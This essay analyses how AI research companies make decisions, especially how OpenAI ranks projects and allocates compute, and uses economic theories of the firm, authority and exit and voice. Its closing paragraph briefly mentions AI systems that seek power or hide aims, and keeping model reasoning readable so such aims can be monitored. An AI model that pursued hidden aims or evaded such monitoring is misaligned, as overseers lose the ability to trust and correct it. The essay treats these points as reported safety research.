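# Who decides inside AI research organisations: hierarchy, voluntary cooperation and employee influence

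## Command, coordination and collective choice in a research organisation

An AI research organisation is a company, or a division of one, that designs and trains artificial intelligence models. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent companies in the United States, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories belong to much larger firms, and DeepSeek is a Chinese company that grew out of an investment fund. All of them employ researchers with firm opinions about what is worth studying, and all have less computing hardware than those researchers would like. Each company has to decide what to study, who gets the hardware and whether a finished model is safe to sell. How it makes these decisions is partly a question of management, but also one of power, because the results affect many people outside the company.

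An AI company repeatedly faces a few kinds of decision. It chooses research topics, such as whether to put ten people on a new training method or on making the present one cheaper. It divides its compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models. Training a leading model occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, during which they cannot answer customers' questions or test a junior researcher's idea. Managers hire and dismiss people. Someone decides whether to publish a result or keep it internal, and whether outsiders may download a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company also decides whether and when to deploy a model, and with what safeguards. Many of the large developers have a safety framework for these deployment decisions, a set of published rules on which risks the company tests for, what safeguards each level of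 risk requires, and who signs off.

The layers that make these decisions are broadly the same everywhere. A researcher designs experiments and picks the next one to run. A team lead sets priorities for a small group and requests compute for it. A research head, whose title may be chief scientist or chief research officer, chooses among the teams. The chief executive decides what the company is trying to build and usually has the last word on release. A board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Google DeepMind and Meta have another layer, because the parent company has its own chief executive and board. This formal hierarchy shows who may overrule whom, but it is a rather poor guide to who does so in practice.

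### Four ways of deciding

The ways people in these companies reach decisions can be sorted by who decides and whether the decision binds people who disagree with it.

Hierarchy, or command, is an arrangement in which a superior's decisions bind subordinates for as long as they stay. Unlike a conscript, an employee can end this obligation by resigning. In coordination, people adjust their choices to one another's, but each keeps the right to decide and to withdraw. Two researchers who swap time slots on a busy machine are coordinating, even if they have no common goal. Voluntary cooperation is coordination towards a shared aim that nobody has ordered the participants to pursue, as when three colleagues from different teams decide to write a paper together. A collective decision is made through a group's procedure, such as a vote, and binds all members, including those who disagreed.

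| Way of deciding | Who decides | Does it bind dissenters? |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy (command) | A superior | Yes, while they stay |
| Coordination | Each person, for themselves | No |
| Voluntary cooperation | Each person, towards an aim they share | No |
| Collective decision | The group, by its procedure | Yes |

A member who loses a vote has to go along with the result, just as a subordinate has to follow an order. In this respect voting is closer to command than to voluntary cooperation, though people tend to group it with cooperation because both seem friendlier than an order. A group that votes separately on several connected questions can also end up with answers that contradict one another. Real organisations combine these arrangements in layers. At the top of a company's hierarchy, for example, the directors vote among themselves, and the chief executive receives the result as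 a command.

An everyday example shows how people can coordinate without orders or votes. Suppose a researcher finds that a model learns just as well after she removes near-duplicates from its training text. She posts the result and the code on the company's internal message board. A colleague on another team reads it and cancels an experiment he had planned on the same question. Another doubts that the finding holds for computer code, says so under the post, and starts her own test. A fourth person borrows the script for an unrelated job. By the end of the week, the four have coordinated their work without anyone telling them to, and each has followed their own judgement. The sceptic still doubts the finding, and the colleague cancelled his experiment because he preferred to use his computing power on a question that was still open.

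A research head who uses her powers might order these four to drop what they are doing and work on the company's next flagship model, on the ground that the company's success matters more than what they find interesting. She might instead order that every researcher get a fixed share of the chips for a project of their own choosing, which no team lead may take away. Both are commands, and team leads who hate the second still have to obey it, but the second protects individual judgement while the first overrides it. So a company with five layers of management may be run to protect its researchers' independence, while one with hardly any managers may expect everyone to put the mission first.

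### Collectivism, and why it is not the opposite of selfishness

The first of those orders has a collectivist aim. Collectivism is the view that a group's aims take priority over its members' own judgement and interests. The table has no row for collectivism because it is a view about what matters.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1945) distinguished two meanings of "individualism" that he thought Plato had deliberately confused. The word can mean the opposite of collectivism or the opposite of altruism. Popper used it only in the first sense, because "egoism" and "selfishness" already cover the second. In his terms, both individualists and collectivists can be either egoists or altruists. Group egoism is common, and Popper gives the example of the egoism of a social class. An individualist can also be an altruist, ready to make sacrifices for other people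 as individuals. Popper's example is Charles Dickens, who hated selfishness and also disliked devotion to anonymous causes.

On Popper's reading, Plato recognised only two of the four ways to combine individualism or collectivism with egoism or altruism. He treated all altruism as collectivism and all individualism as egoism, so anyone who would not give up their own interests for the whole had to be selfish. Bailly points out in *Popper on Justice in Plato*, a summary for university students, that if there can be unselfish individualists, it does not follow that people ought to be collectivists.

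In an office, it is easy to confuse collectivism with altruism and individualism with selfishness. Staff who will do anything to see their company beat its rivals are collectivists, but as a group they are extremely selfish. An engineer who refuses to work on a product because she thinks it will hurt some of its users is acting on her own judgement for the sake of others. If her manager answers that she is not a team player, he is mistaking her individualism for selfishness.

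Popper's reading of Plato has many critics, and Bailly remarks that Popper rails at Plato more than he argues that people are altruistic. Neither criticism undermines the distinction, which needs only one example of each of the four combinations. Popper's quotations also help explain why people conflate collectivism with command. In Plato's *Laws*, the individual exists for the sake of the whole, and therefore nobody should ever be without a leader, or get up, wash or eat except when told to. A reader who finds the two ideas together in Plato may well assume that they always go together.

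The four boxes do not settle how to divide computing power. When two teams need the same eight thousand chips at the same time, their interests conflict, because every hour that goes to one is an hour the other loses. The economist Ludwig von Mises argued in *Socialism* that Enlightenment individualism had never meant a cult of the individual, because it started from a harmony of interests in which the supposed conflict between the individual's purposes and society's did not really exist. That may be true of a whole economy over the long run, but one of the two teams still has to give way now. An observer will often be unable to tell whether that team was persuaded on the merits or simply put the company first.

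### Why companies give orders at all

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why a market economy contains firms, where people work under a boss, if people can coordinate their work without orders. His fellow economists liked to describe an economy that coordinates itself, with workers moving from one place to another when the pay on offer changes. Coase observed that inside a firm, a workman moves from department Y to department X because somebody orders him to.

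Coase argued that using a market has costs. People have to find out prices, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces this long series of contracts with a single one, under which the employee, for a certain pay, agrees to obey an employer's directions "within certain limits". The contract states only the limits because the employer does not yet know what he will want, and the further ahead it runs, the less he can specify. The employee may not mind which of several tasks she gets, but the choice matters a good deal to the employer, who can make it only later. Coase thought that this applied far more strongly to labour than to goods.

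Research is one of the clearest examples of work that can't be specified in advance. Nobody can write a contract in January for the experiments that will look worth running in June. By Coase's reasoning, a laboratory should therefore hire employees with loosely defined duties and tell them later what to do, as AI companies mostly do.

The open contract looks less comfortable to the employee than to the manager. Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* warns people who study the dangers of AI against joining the companies that build it, partly because managers can assign them research they never signed up to do: "You can abide, or get fired." That is a fair description of an ordinary employment contract, but Ellen's argument rests on the form of the contract and doesn't show how often managers in AI companies use this power or how much they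 lose when they do.

Coase also had to explain why the whole economy is not one giant firm. He argued that as a firm takes on more, the cost of organising each further transaction tends to rise, and the person in charge eventually fails to put people and equipment where they are worth most. Such mistakes become more common when activities are dissimilar, when they are far apart, and when conditions change quickly. The firm stops growing when organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm. Two of these conditions, dissimilar activities and rapid change, closely fit an AI laboratory.

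Coase's examples suggest that sharing a large machine need not put workers under its owner's command. In a footnote, he discusses the economist Maurice Dobb's observation that the factory in Russia lost its reason to exist when bonded labour ended, and came back only when power machinery drew workers into one place. A computing cluster may draw AI researchers together in the same way. But weavers in the Lancashire cotton industry could rent power and workshop space and get their looms and yarn on credit, so they used a shared engine without working for its owner. Cloud companies rent out chips on similar terms today. Coase also noted that a department store may assign floor space to its sections by authority or let them bid for it. A research head could likewise give each team a budget and let the teams bid for chips.

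Coase explains why a laboratory has a boss, but not how the boss should allocate the computing cluster. Bidding would work tolerably for small experiments but badly for a training run that needs most of the cluster at once, because there are only two or three possible bidders, all spending the company's money. Coase also treats "the entrepreneur" as a single person, or at least a single will, and so does not address which layer of the company should direct the work.

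In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz (1972) argued that employers have no special power over their employees. They compared an employer to a grocer's customer, who can ask for tuna rather than bread, take her business elsewhere if the grocer refuses, and sue if he cheats her. They argued that an employer who tells a secretary to type a letter rather than file a document is in the same position. In their view, the employer's only real sanction is to stop dealing with the secretary, who can also stop dealing with the employer.

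In their theory, team production sets a firm apart. When two men lift a crate into a lorry together, no one can tell from the crate's movement how hard each man lifted, so each has a reason to slack. The team does better if someone watches. To give the watcher a reason to watch well, the others let him keep whatever is left after they are paid and give him the right to change who is on the team. On this account, the boss is a kind of specialist whom the workers themselves have reason to want.

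Alchian and Demsetz's comparison of an employer to a grocer's customer is useful because it shows how much an employer's authority depends on people continuing to turn up. Their account fits an AI laboratory less well in two ways. First, it relies on supervision, and they recognised that a lawyer preparing a case is harder to supervise than dockers loading a lorry, because the lawyer does the work in his head. The same is true of a researcher. Second, a customer who walks out of a shop loses nothing, but a researcher who leaves an AI company loses access to the chips, the code and the half-trained model. Oliver Hart and John Moore (1990) built a theory on that difference in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*. They argued that whoever owns the equipment other people need to be productive has a hold over them that a mere trading partner lacks. That hold is strong for a researcher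 who needs ten thousand chips to test an idea, at least until a rival company with its own chips makes an offer.

### What the person at the top cannot know

Coase had said that managers of large firms will misplace resources, but he did not explain much about why. Hayek (1945) gave a reason in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He was arguing against central planning of whole economies, but his argument also applies to any organisation in which one person allocates what others use. Hayek wrote that everybody plans, and that the dispute is only about whether one authority should plan for the whole system or many separate people should plan. In his view, the better arrangement is the one that makes fuller use of the knowledge people already have.

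Much of that knowledge is about "the particular circumstances of time and place" rather than the kind found in textbooks, such as knowing that a machine stands half idle, that a colleague has an unused skill, or that there is spare stock in a shed. Nearly everyone has some of it, but it is useful only if they make the decision or take an active part in it. They cannot simply pass it to a central office, because compiling statistics means grouping unlike things together, and the differences lost may be the ones that matter. Hayek concluded that decisions that depend on such knowledge have to be left to "the man on the spot".

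The man on the spot cannot see the rest of the system. Hayek's solution was prices. If a source of tin dries up or a new use for tin appears, the price rises. Users everywhere then economise on tin, though hardly any of them know or need to know which of these happened. Thousands of people move in the right direction without anyone giving an order.

A researcher in a laboratory may have local knowledge that does not fit in the weekly summary that reaches the research head. She may know that the early part of a training run looks odd in a way she has seen before, or that a dataset everyone relies on has a fault. But Hayek conceded in passing that a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position to command the best *scientific* knowledge, though he added that this only moves the difficulty to choosing the experts. His concession matters a good deal for AI companies, because much of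 what a laboratory has to judge is scientific, and a handful of its most experienced people may well judge better than any single team which line of work will succeed.

A shared computing cluster complicates the case for both central and local control. Hayek's first example of local knowledge was a machine not fully employed, but scheduling software can now show a manager every idle chip in the building. Judging whether the job running on a chip is worthwhile still takes local knowledge. However, there is usually no price to coordinate local decisions. Unless the company charges teams internally for compute, a team lead has no signal of what other teams would do with the same chips, and every reason to ask for plenty. The largest runs are even harder to decentralise. Users of tin can each cut back a little, and the small cuts add up, but a company deciding whether to commit most of its cluster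 to one model for three months faces a single yes-or-no decision. Decentralising that decision would only change who makes it.

### Scientists in sight of one another

*The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) sets out to explain how scientists who have never met build on each other's work without prices to coordinate them. Michael Polanyi, a former professor of physical chemistry, first argues that scientists who each choose their own problems are in fact cooperating. He imagined them cut off from each other. People shelling peas would shell just as many in separate rooms, but scientists in separate rooms would work for a while on the problems they already had, then run out of good ones, and progress would stop. He concluded that scientists had been coordinating their efforts all along, by each adjusting to the results others had published.

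Polanyi illustrated the principle with a team of helpers trying to finish a jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If they divide the pieces equally and each works alone, almost nothing will fit. If each helper has a full duplicate set, the team will do little better than its best member. They do better by building one puzzle in sight of each other, each acting on their own initiative, so that whenever one helper fits a piece, the rest look for the next step it has made possible. Polanyi argued that if a single person directed every move, the team's effectiveness would fall to what that person could think of.

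This is coordination in the sense of the table, but Polanyi stressed that it still involves authority. Scientists judge one another's work by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. The first two criteria reward conformity, while the third rewards dissent. No one can judge the whole of science, but each scientist can judge the fields next to their own, and these overlapping judgements form a common opinion that determines who gets posts, which papers appear and where grants go. Polanyi wrote that this authority "is established between scientists, not above them". A young scientist whose paper is rejected may find it hard to tell the difference, but no single referee can order her to stop her research.

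In 1945 the committee that distributed government money to British universities asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to list neglected subjects so that research could develop in a balanced way. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and thought it vague and trivial. A year later the Society sent the universities seven recommendations for new schools of research. One was for a school of analytical chemistry, which was in Polanyi's own field, but nobody in Manchester ever mentioned it to him. He concluded that a central authority cannot improve on what scientists do spontaneously. The episode is too weak to establish this, because the Society had only sent advice with no money attached, which everyone ignored. It doesn't show what would have happened if the Society had controlled the laboratories' equipment.

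The philosopher Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes seriously Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science but thinks his main conclusions should be more moderate. They need even more moderation when applied to AI companies, because Polanyi expressly set aside the work of industrial and government laboratories. His principle describes the four researchers and their message board rather well. It describes relations between companies less well the more results they keep secret, because helpers who can't see each other's progress are in effect solving separate puzzles. A wrong guess in a jigsaw also wastes only a few seconds, whereas a failed experiment can waste costly resources. Polanyi wanted scientific opinion to steer such resources, in the form of grants, to the most promising people and subjects, but this presupposes a fund that somebody can divide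 into many parts.

The essay *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* distinguishes two ways of organising large scientific projects. In top-down projects, a government sets a narrow goal and gathers the talent, as in the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Human Genome Project. In bottom-up projects, scientists who need an instrument none of them could afford alone pool their resources and ask governments for money together. Large telescopes and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, are examples. Contributors pay a share of the cost and receive a stake in the project.

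The top-down cases challenge Polanyi's claim that central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill". The Human Genome Project made progress, although biologists complained at the time that its fixed goal would stifle curiosity. Polanyi could reply, with some justification, that the project applied a method whose principles others had already discovered by pursuing their own interests. CERN challenges the opposite view, that a giant machine needs a commander, because its users are physicists from many institutions with questions of their own. Yet they must still settle on one accelerator and one timetable, and those who preferred another design have to accept the choice. Such conflicts can even end a project. In the 1990s, leading physicists from another branch of the subject testified to the US Congress against the Superconducting Super Collider, a planned particle accelerator,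 because they feared for their own funding, and the government cancelled it.

A very large shared machine does not require hierarchy, but a boss or a body with a procedure must make some decisions that bind people who disagree. Coordination alone cannot settle those few decisions, though researchers can coordinate on other work as far as the remaining chips allow. AI researchers have a further disadvantage compared with physicists because they cannot easily pool their resources and build their own machine. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* observes that AI companies hold the largest share of the infrastructure. The binding decisions therefore fall to whoever has the right to make them inside a company.

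### Holding the right to decide, and deciding

The person with the right to make a decision is not always the person who makes it. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) modelled this difference formally in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, which a contract, charter or company policy confers. Real authority is effective control over the decision. A superior who knows much less about a matter than her subordinate will usually do best to approve what he proposes, provided that their interests are not too far apart. The subordinate then in effect makes the decision, although his superior keeps the right to refuse.

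Suppose a chief executive must sign off on a new model and has a two-page summary of the safety tests. The people who chose the tests, ran them and wrote the summary have already made much of his decision. If he distrusts them, he can regain some real authority by asking for the raw results or hiring someone to review them, but this takes up his time. A board that meets every couple of months and learns about the company mainly from the chief executive depends on him in the same way. Formal authority still matters, because people fall back on it in disputes, and a superior who has approved forty proposals in a row can still refuse the next one.

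Employees low in the hierarchy, who have no formal say and little private information, can still influence decisions in two ways, which the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) called exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit is leaving an organisation, or credibly threatening to. Voice is trying to change it from within by objecting, petitioning or reporting. Economists had mostly studied exit, such as customers switching brands, and political scientists had mostly studied voice. Hirschman studied how the two interact. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. But where leaving is very easy, the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained loudest, are often the first to go. When parents who care about a failing state school move their children to a private one, the state school loses its best critics. In Hirschman's account, loyalty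 keeps such people in an organisation long enough to object.

Hirschman's point about critics who leave has a parallel in an old argument about whether people worried about AI should take jobs at the companies building it. In the discussion under Ellen's post, one commenter argued that if such a person turns the job down, someone less able and less worried will fill it, so refusing changes little. The commenter also thought that organisations drift towards the beliefs of their more persuasive members, and that managers find it easier to dismiss a safety researcher, whose job is to worry, than a worried engineer who builds the models. Ellen, answering a similar question, thought it limiting to consider the choice only one person at a time. If the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours and like-minded groups stopped recommending these jobs and openly called the work harmful, Ellen argued,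 a whole community would become aware that it might have to start restricting that work. Ellen also urged insiders to take evidence of harm to lawyers and regulators, which is a form of voice directed outside the company.

Neither side had figures, and which side is right depends on how easily a company can replace people. A company that can fill a post within a month loses little when an employee resigns in protest, and she gives up her voice in its decisions for little gain. If she is one of the few people who know how to do something, the company may concede a lot to keep her. It may also concede a lot to keep a large number of ordinary employees who threaten to leave together, but such a threat is hard to organise because each of them would rather not be the first to sign.

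## How OpenAI ranks research projects and shares out computing power

Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, run research at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They set its direction together, and Chen also decides which projects get chips. Both work under Sam Altman, the chief executive. In Geoffrey Woo's *Leaked AI secrets at Anti Fund Summit* (2025), a recorded talk from September 2025, Chen said that OpenAI had 400 or 500 research staff and that he had deliberately kept the number down while the rest of the company doubled. He also said he could use three times as much compute immediately and would need perhaps two weeks to find work for ten times as much.

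### From a spreadsheet to chips

Every month or two, Chen and Pachocki go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one and rank them. Chen described this in a December 2025 podcast interview, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*. They rank the projects with a long-term goal in mind. In an earlier joint interview, a16z's *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), they said this goal was an automated researcher, an AI system that discovers new ideas, including ideas for improving AI.

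The ranking guides who gets compute. Chen wants everyone in research to know the core priorities, and he communicates them in words and through the allocation, so a team can infer its priority from the number of chips it receives. Other work may continue, but it has to be "clearly number two". He finds it hardest to tell people that the company can't fund their project for now. He also told Core Memory that researchers get very creative about backroom deals for chips, so some coordination evidently happens outside the official allocation.

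By June 2026 Chen was describing a more directed system. In Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), he listed three main areas of research. Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge from large amounts of data, reinforcement learning teaches it to reason by rewarding successful attempts, and alignment and post-training shape how it behaves. Each research group ties perhaps three to five bets into the company's roadmap, and those bets get large blocks of compute. Managers also get a flexible pool of compute, which they can use for ideas they believe in or to adjust the amounts set from above. Chen said he didn't like micromanaging his managers. The roadmap rarely changes, but each round of allocation is a chance to check whether people and chips are in the right places.

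In an interview from around March 2026, which The Transcript Desk published as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki said that OpenAI reserves its largest block of compute, a large part of the total, for the methods that scale best, meaning those that keep improving as they get more chips. He asks whether the researchers understand a method, whether it will scale, and whether later work can build on it. He conceded that this is not always the most efficient use of the chips, because they could speed up many smaller projects a little. But he thinks a company that keeps dividing its compute that way has too little left for what matters most.

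Researchers also influence the roadmap. Chen told Latent Space that research managers are often the people who did the best research before, so their enthusiasm carries weight, but that a researcher with hard evidence can prove them wrong. Some core parts of the roadmap began with one person's conviction. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also needed support from leadership. Many people at OpenAI asked why they should try something new when the existing training methods worked so well, and researchers might well have rejected the idea if they had voted on it at the start. Chen credits Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then chief scientist, with pushing the idea, and says it took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind it.

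### Mini-executives and second-class citizens

People who worked under this system disagree about how free it is. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to the summer of 2025, described the company as "incredibly bottoms-up" in *Reflections on OpenAI* (calv.info). When he arrived and asked for the next quarter's roadmap, colleagues told him there wasn't one, though one existed by the time he wrote. The head of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, advised him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". Three or four Codex prototypes were circulating before the company chose one to launch. Small groups had usually started such projects without asking permission, and others joined when a project showed promise. When the Codex team needed experienced engineers from ChatGPT, it asked their managers and had two the next day.

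This was voluntary cooperation of the kind Polanyi admired, but it took place within limits others had set. OpenAI had already adopted the goal of launching a coding agent in 2025. Building a prototype also takes few chips compared with training a leading model. French-Owen wrote that most ideas start as small experiments and go into a bigger run if the results look good. A researcher can take only the first of those steps without anyone else's agreement.

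The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) drew on accounts from ten current and former employees. Researchers at OpenAI, as at other large technology companies, apply to top executives for computing credits. Several people said that in recent months, researchers who didn't work on large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, had often been refused credits or given too few to test their ideas properly. Teams working on Sora and DALL-E, which generate video and images, felt neglected. One former senior employee recalled feeling like a "second-class citizen" compared with people on the main projects.

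Chen rejected this account. He told the newspaper that long-term, foundational research still took most of OpenAI's compute and investment, with hundreds of bottom-up projects. He had earlier said on Core Memory that exploration used more compute than training the finished models. The ten employees may have had grievances, and Chen had a company to defend, but their statements are compatible, because a company can spend most of its compute on exploration and still spend nearly all of that on exploring language models.

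The clearest case is Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led work on reasoning and left in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to study continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without forgetting what it knew. According to people close to him, the leadership rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and the dispute ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute told The Irish Times that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising.

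About two months later, Pachocki said, according to The Transcript Desk's transcript, that the excitement about continual learning confused him a little. He argued that language models can already learn from material in their context and that OpenAI was training them to do so better. He agreed with the goal and thought that more pre-training and reinforcement learning had brought the most progress towards it. Tworek, a senior researcher with a strong record, thus disagreed with the chief scientist about the method. Formal authority settled the matter, because Tworek could not test his idea at scale without the company's chips. He said he was leaving to explore research that was hard to do at OpenAI.

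### Why a hundred researchers may fail to pool their chips

Suppose OpenAI stopped directing compute and instead divided 8,000 chips equally among 100 researchers, giving each 80. A researcher can use her 80 chips to run an experiment worth 1 point to her. A training run on 6,000 chips would produce a much better model, worth 3 points to each of the 100 researchers because all of them would build on it. The run needs 75 researchers to lend their chips, and each lender gives up her own experiment.

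If the run goes ahead, the group gets 100 × 3 points from the model and 25 × 1 from the remaining experiments, 325 in total. If everyone keeps their chips, the total is 100. Even the lenders do better with the run, getting 3 points each rather than 1. But a researcher who keeps her chips while 75 others lend theirs gets 4.

She loses 1 point by lending, whatever the others do. She gains 3 points from it only if exactly 74 others lend, so that her chips complete the run. She should therefore lend only if she thinks the chance of this is more than one in three. If each of the other 99 independently lends with a probability of 75%, the chance that exactly 74 lend is about 9%, and no other probability shared by all 99 makes it appreciably higher. So she keeps her chips, the others reason in the same way, and the run never starts.

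The run could still happen if 75 specific people agreed to lend their chips and each trusted the other 74 to do the same. But someone would have to choose the 75, and each of them would rather be one of the 25 who don't lend. Even an unselfish researcher will keep her chips if she believes her experiment will do more good than the big model.

Conditional pledges help, because a researcher who offers her chips only if at least 74 others do too no longer risks giving up her experiment for nothing. She may still hold back and hope that enough others pledge. If the run needed all 8,000 chips, no one would be tempted to do this, but any one person could block the run. A lender could also change her mind in the fifth week and stall a run that had already used many chip-hours.

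A small team whose members have worked together for years may solve the problem through favours and reputation, but a hundred people will probably need a binding decision. If they voted on whether to choose 75 lenders by lot, all of them should vote yes, because each could then expect 3.25 points rather than 1. At OpenAI, the research heads make the binding decision.

Central allocation also has a downside. The example has so far counted a loss of one point for each of the 75 cancelled experiments, but the value of exploratory research is seldom spread so evenly. Suppose instead that one experiment in 50 produces an idea worth 200 points to the company and the rest lead nowhere. The average experiment is then worth 4 points, and cancelling 75 at random loses 300 points on average, as many as the training run adds. There is a 78% chance that at least one of the cancelled experiments would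 have produced such an idea. This loss is harder to see than the finished model, because nobody will ever know which experiment it was.

A good ranking reduces this loss. On average, two of the hundred experiments would have succeeded. If the research head can choose 25 survivors that include one of the two, she loses 200 points rather than 300 and the run is worthwhile. If she tends to cut unfashionable ideas and those are the good ones, she would do better choosing at random. Another risk of central choice is that a chief scientist with a mistaken theory of what scales will apply it to all 300 projects, whereas a hundred researchers who pick their own experiments will not all make the same mistakes.

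Chen suggested that ideas are scarce when the host of *Tech Unheard Episode 7*, a podcast from the chip designer Arm, asked him what the industry needed, apart from chips, to go faster. He answered that it needed many more researchers and ideas. This makes small experiments look more valuable than their share of the cluster suggests. It doesn't refute Pachocki's rule, because an idea isn't worth much if nobody tests it at scale. The flexible pools are a compromise between small experiments and tests at scale, but outsiders can't judge how good a compromise without knowing how large the pools are.

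### What an overloaded manager approves

If Chen and Pachocki each spent a full 40-hour week on their spreadsheet, they would have eight minutes for each project. In the joint interview with a16z, they said research is hard to judge quickly because most of what a researcher tries will fail, and a software bug can go unnoticed for months and invalidate every experiment in the meantime. A boss who sees a run of bad results can't easily tell whether the idea is bad or the test is faulty, but the researcher who wrote the code has a better chance.

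Aghion and Tirole's 1997 paper on formal and real authority models this situation. A manager and a researcher face several possible projects that look alike until someone investigates them. Some are so bad that choosing without investigating is worse than doing nothing. The manager learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the researcher with probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but the extra effort is a burden to them.

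The manager's favourite project is worth B to her, and the researcher's favourite is worth b to him. If his favourite goes ahead, she gets αB, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well his choice suits her. If hers goes ahead, he gets βb. The manager has formal authority, so when she is informed, she picks her favourite. When only the researcher is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because αB is better than nothing. When neither is informed, they do nothing. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

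Manager: E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB − cost of E

Researcher: E·βb + (1 − E)·e·b − cost of e

The researcher's real authority is (1 − E)·e, the probability that he in effect makes the decision. An extra bit of investigation is worth (1 − E)·b to him, so the more often he expects her to overrule him, the less he investigates.

For a numerical case, let B and b both be 10 and β be 0.5. The researcher's cost is 5e². The manager's is 6E² when she has few projects to look after and 14E² when she is overloaded. Each chooses the effort that is best for them given the other's. For the researcher, this means e = 1 − E. For the manager, it means 12E = 10(1 − αe) when she has time, and 28E = 10(1 − αe) when she is overloaded. Solving the two equations together gives these results:

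| How well his choice suits her (α) | Manager | E | e | Researcher in effect decides | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Has time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% | 5.50 |
| 0.8 | Overloaded | 0.10 | 0.90 | 81% | 7.34 |
| 0.2 | Has time | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4% | 4.24 |
| 0.2 | Overloaded | 0.31 | 0.69 | 48% | 2.71 |

When their interests are close, overloading his manager raises the researcher's real authority from 25% to 81%, though she keeps all her formal rights. She also gains from the overload, because he knows she will seldom overrule him and so investigates more, and she gets most of the benefit. Aghion and Tirole argued that a superior may therefore want to take on more subordinates than she can properly supervise. When their interests are far apart, overload leaves her much worse off, because he investigates more but proposes things she has little use for.

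She could also give him the formal right to decide. With these numbers, he would then always investigate and she would never need to, so she would get 8 points if α is 0.8 but only 2 if it is 0.2. Chen delegates in this way when he gives managers he trusts a flexible pool of chips to use as they like. Because the pool is limited, he can lose no more than the chips in it.

The model leaves out competition for chips, which matters a great deal at OpenAI. Its uninformed manager approves proposals because the alternative is to do nothing, whereas Chen can give the chips to someone else. Suppose the same chips would bring the manager 3 points on another project. She should then approve a proposal she expects to bring her 8 and refuse one she expects to bring 2, without investigating either. Researchers whose work looks close to the company's main bets would have a great deal of freedom, while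 people who had barely looked at the other researchers' proposals would refuse them. French-Owen's account of mini-executives and The Irish Times's account of second-class citizens could both be accurate descriptions of such a system.

Tworek's case fits the model less well. He and Pachocki seem to have disagreed about science rather than had conflicting interests, and Pachocki knew the subject well, so this was probably an informed superior using his formal authority. In the model, such a manager always picks the project that is best for her, but a real manager can be well informed and still be wrong about an experiment that nobody has run.

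### The fifth of compute promised to Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised 20% of the compute it had secured up to that date to a four-year project on "superalignment", the problem of ensuring that AI systems far more intelligent than humans act on human intentions. Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike announced the project, as Fortune (2023) reported, and warned that such systems could be very dangerous. Leike, who had joined OpenAI from DeepMind in 2021, co-led the new team and discussed it on AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

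OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team could be read in two ways. Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured enough chips to supply 100 units of compute a year. The team might have expected 20 units in each of the next four years, or 20 units in total, which is 5 a year. Neither amount would grow with the company. If OpenAI had 1,000 units a year by 2027, Superalignment would get only 2% of them even under the more generous reading.

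Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Later that month, about half a dozen people familiar with the team told a reporter that it had never received close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. These people were anonymous, but their account was consistent with Leike's public complaint.

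The team had been promised chips but did not control them, so it still had to ask for them, and the people it asked could refuse. In *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), the economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy argued that a boss can only lend a subordinate the right to decide, because she can always take it back. She keeps her word as long as the trust she would lose by breaking it outweighs what she would gain. After ChatGPT's success, chips reserved for a problem years away could have served paying customers or trained the next model, so the gain from breaking this promise probably kept rising. A fixed block of chips that only Leike could assign would have been harder to take back, because someone would have had to remove it openly.

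OpenAI has since closed other teams with related aims. In October 2024, when Miles Brundage left, it disbanded the AGI Readiness team he led, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI. In February 2026 it closed Mission Alignment, a small team set up in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission. Andrea Vallone, who had led research on how models should behave, moved to OpenAI's rival Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her departure told The Irish Times that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT.

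Safety work continued in other parts of the company. French-Owen wrote on calv.info in 2025 that a large number of people were developing safety systems. Most of the work he saw dealt with practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons; less dealt with AI systems that seek power. He thought OpenAI should publish far more of this safety work. According to The Transcript Desk's transcript, Pachocki said that OpenAI treats alignment as a core part of its research and invests heavily in studying which values a model falls back on in unfamiliar situations. The company also avoids training a model's written reasoning to look good, so that researchers can read it for signs of hidden aims.

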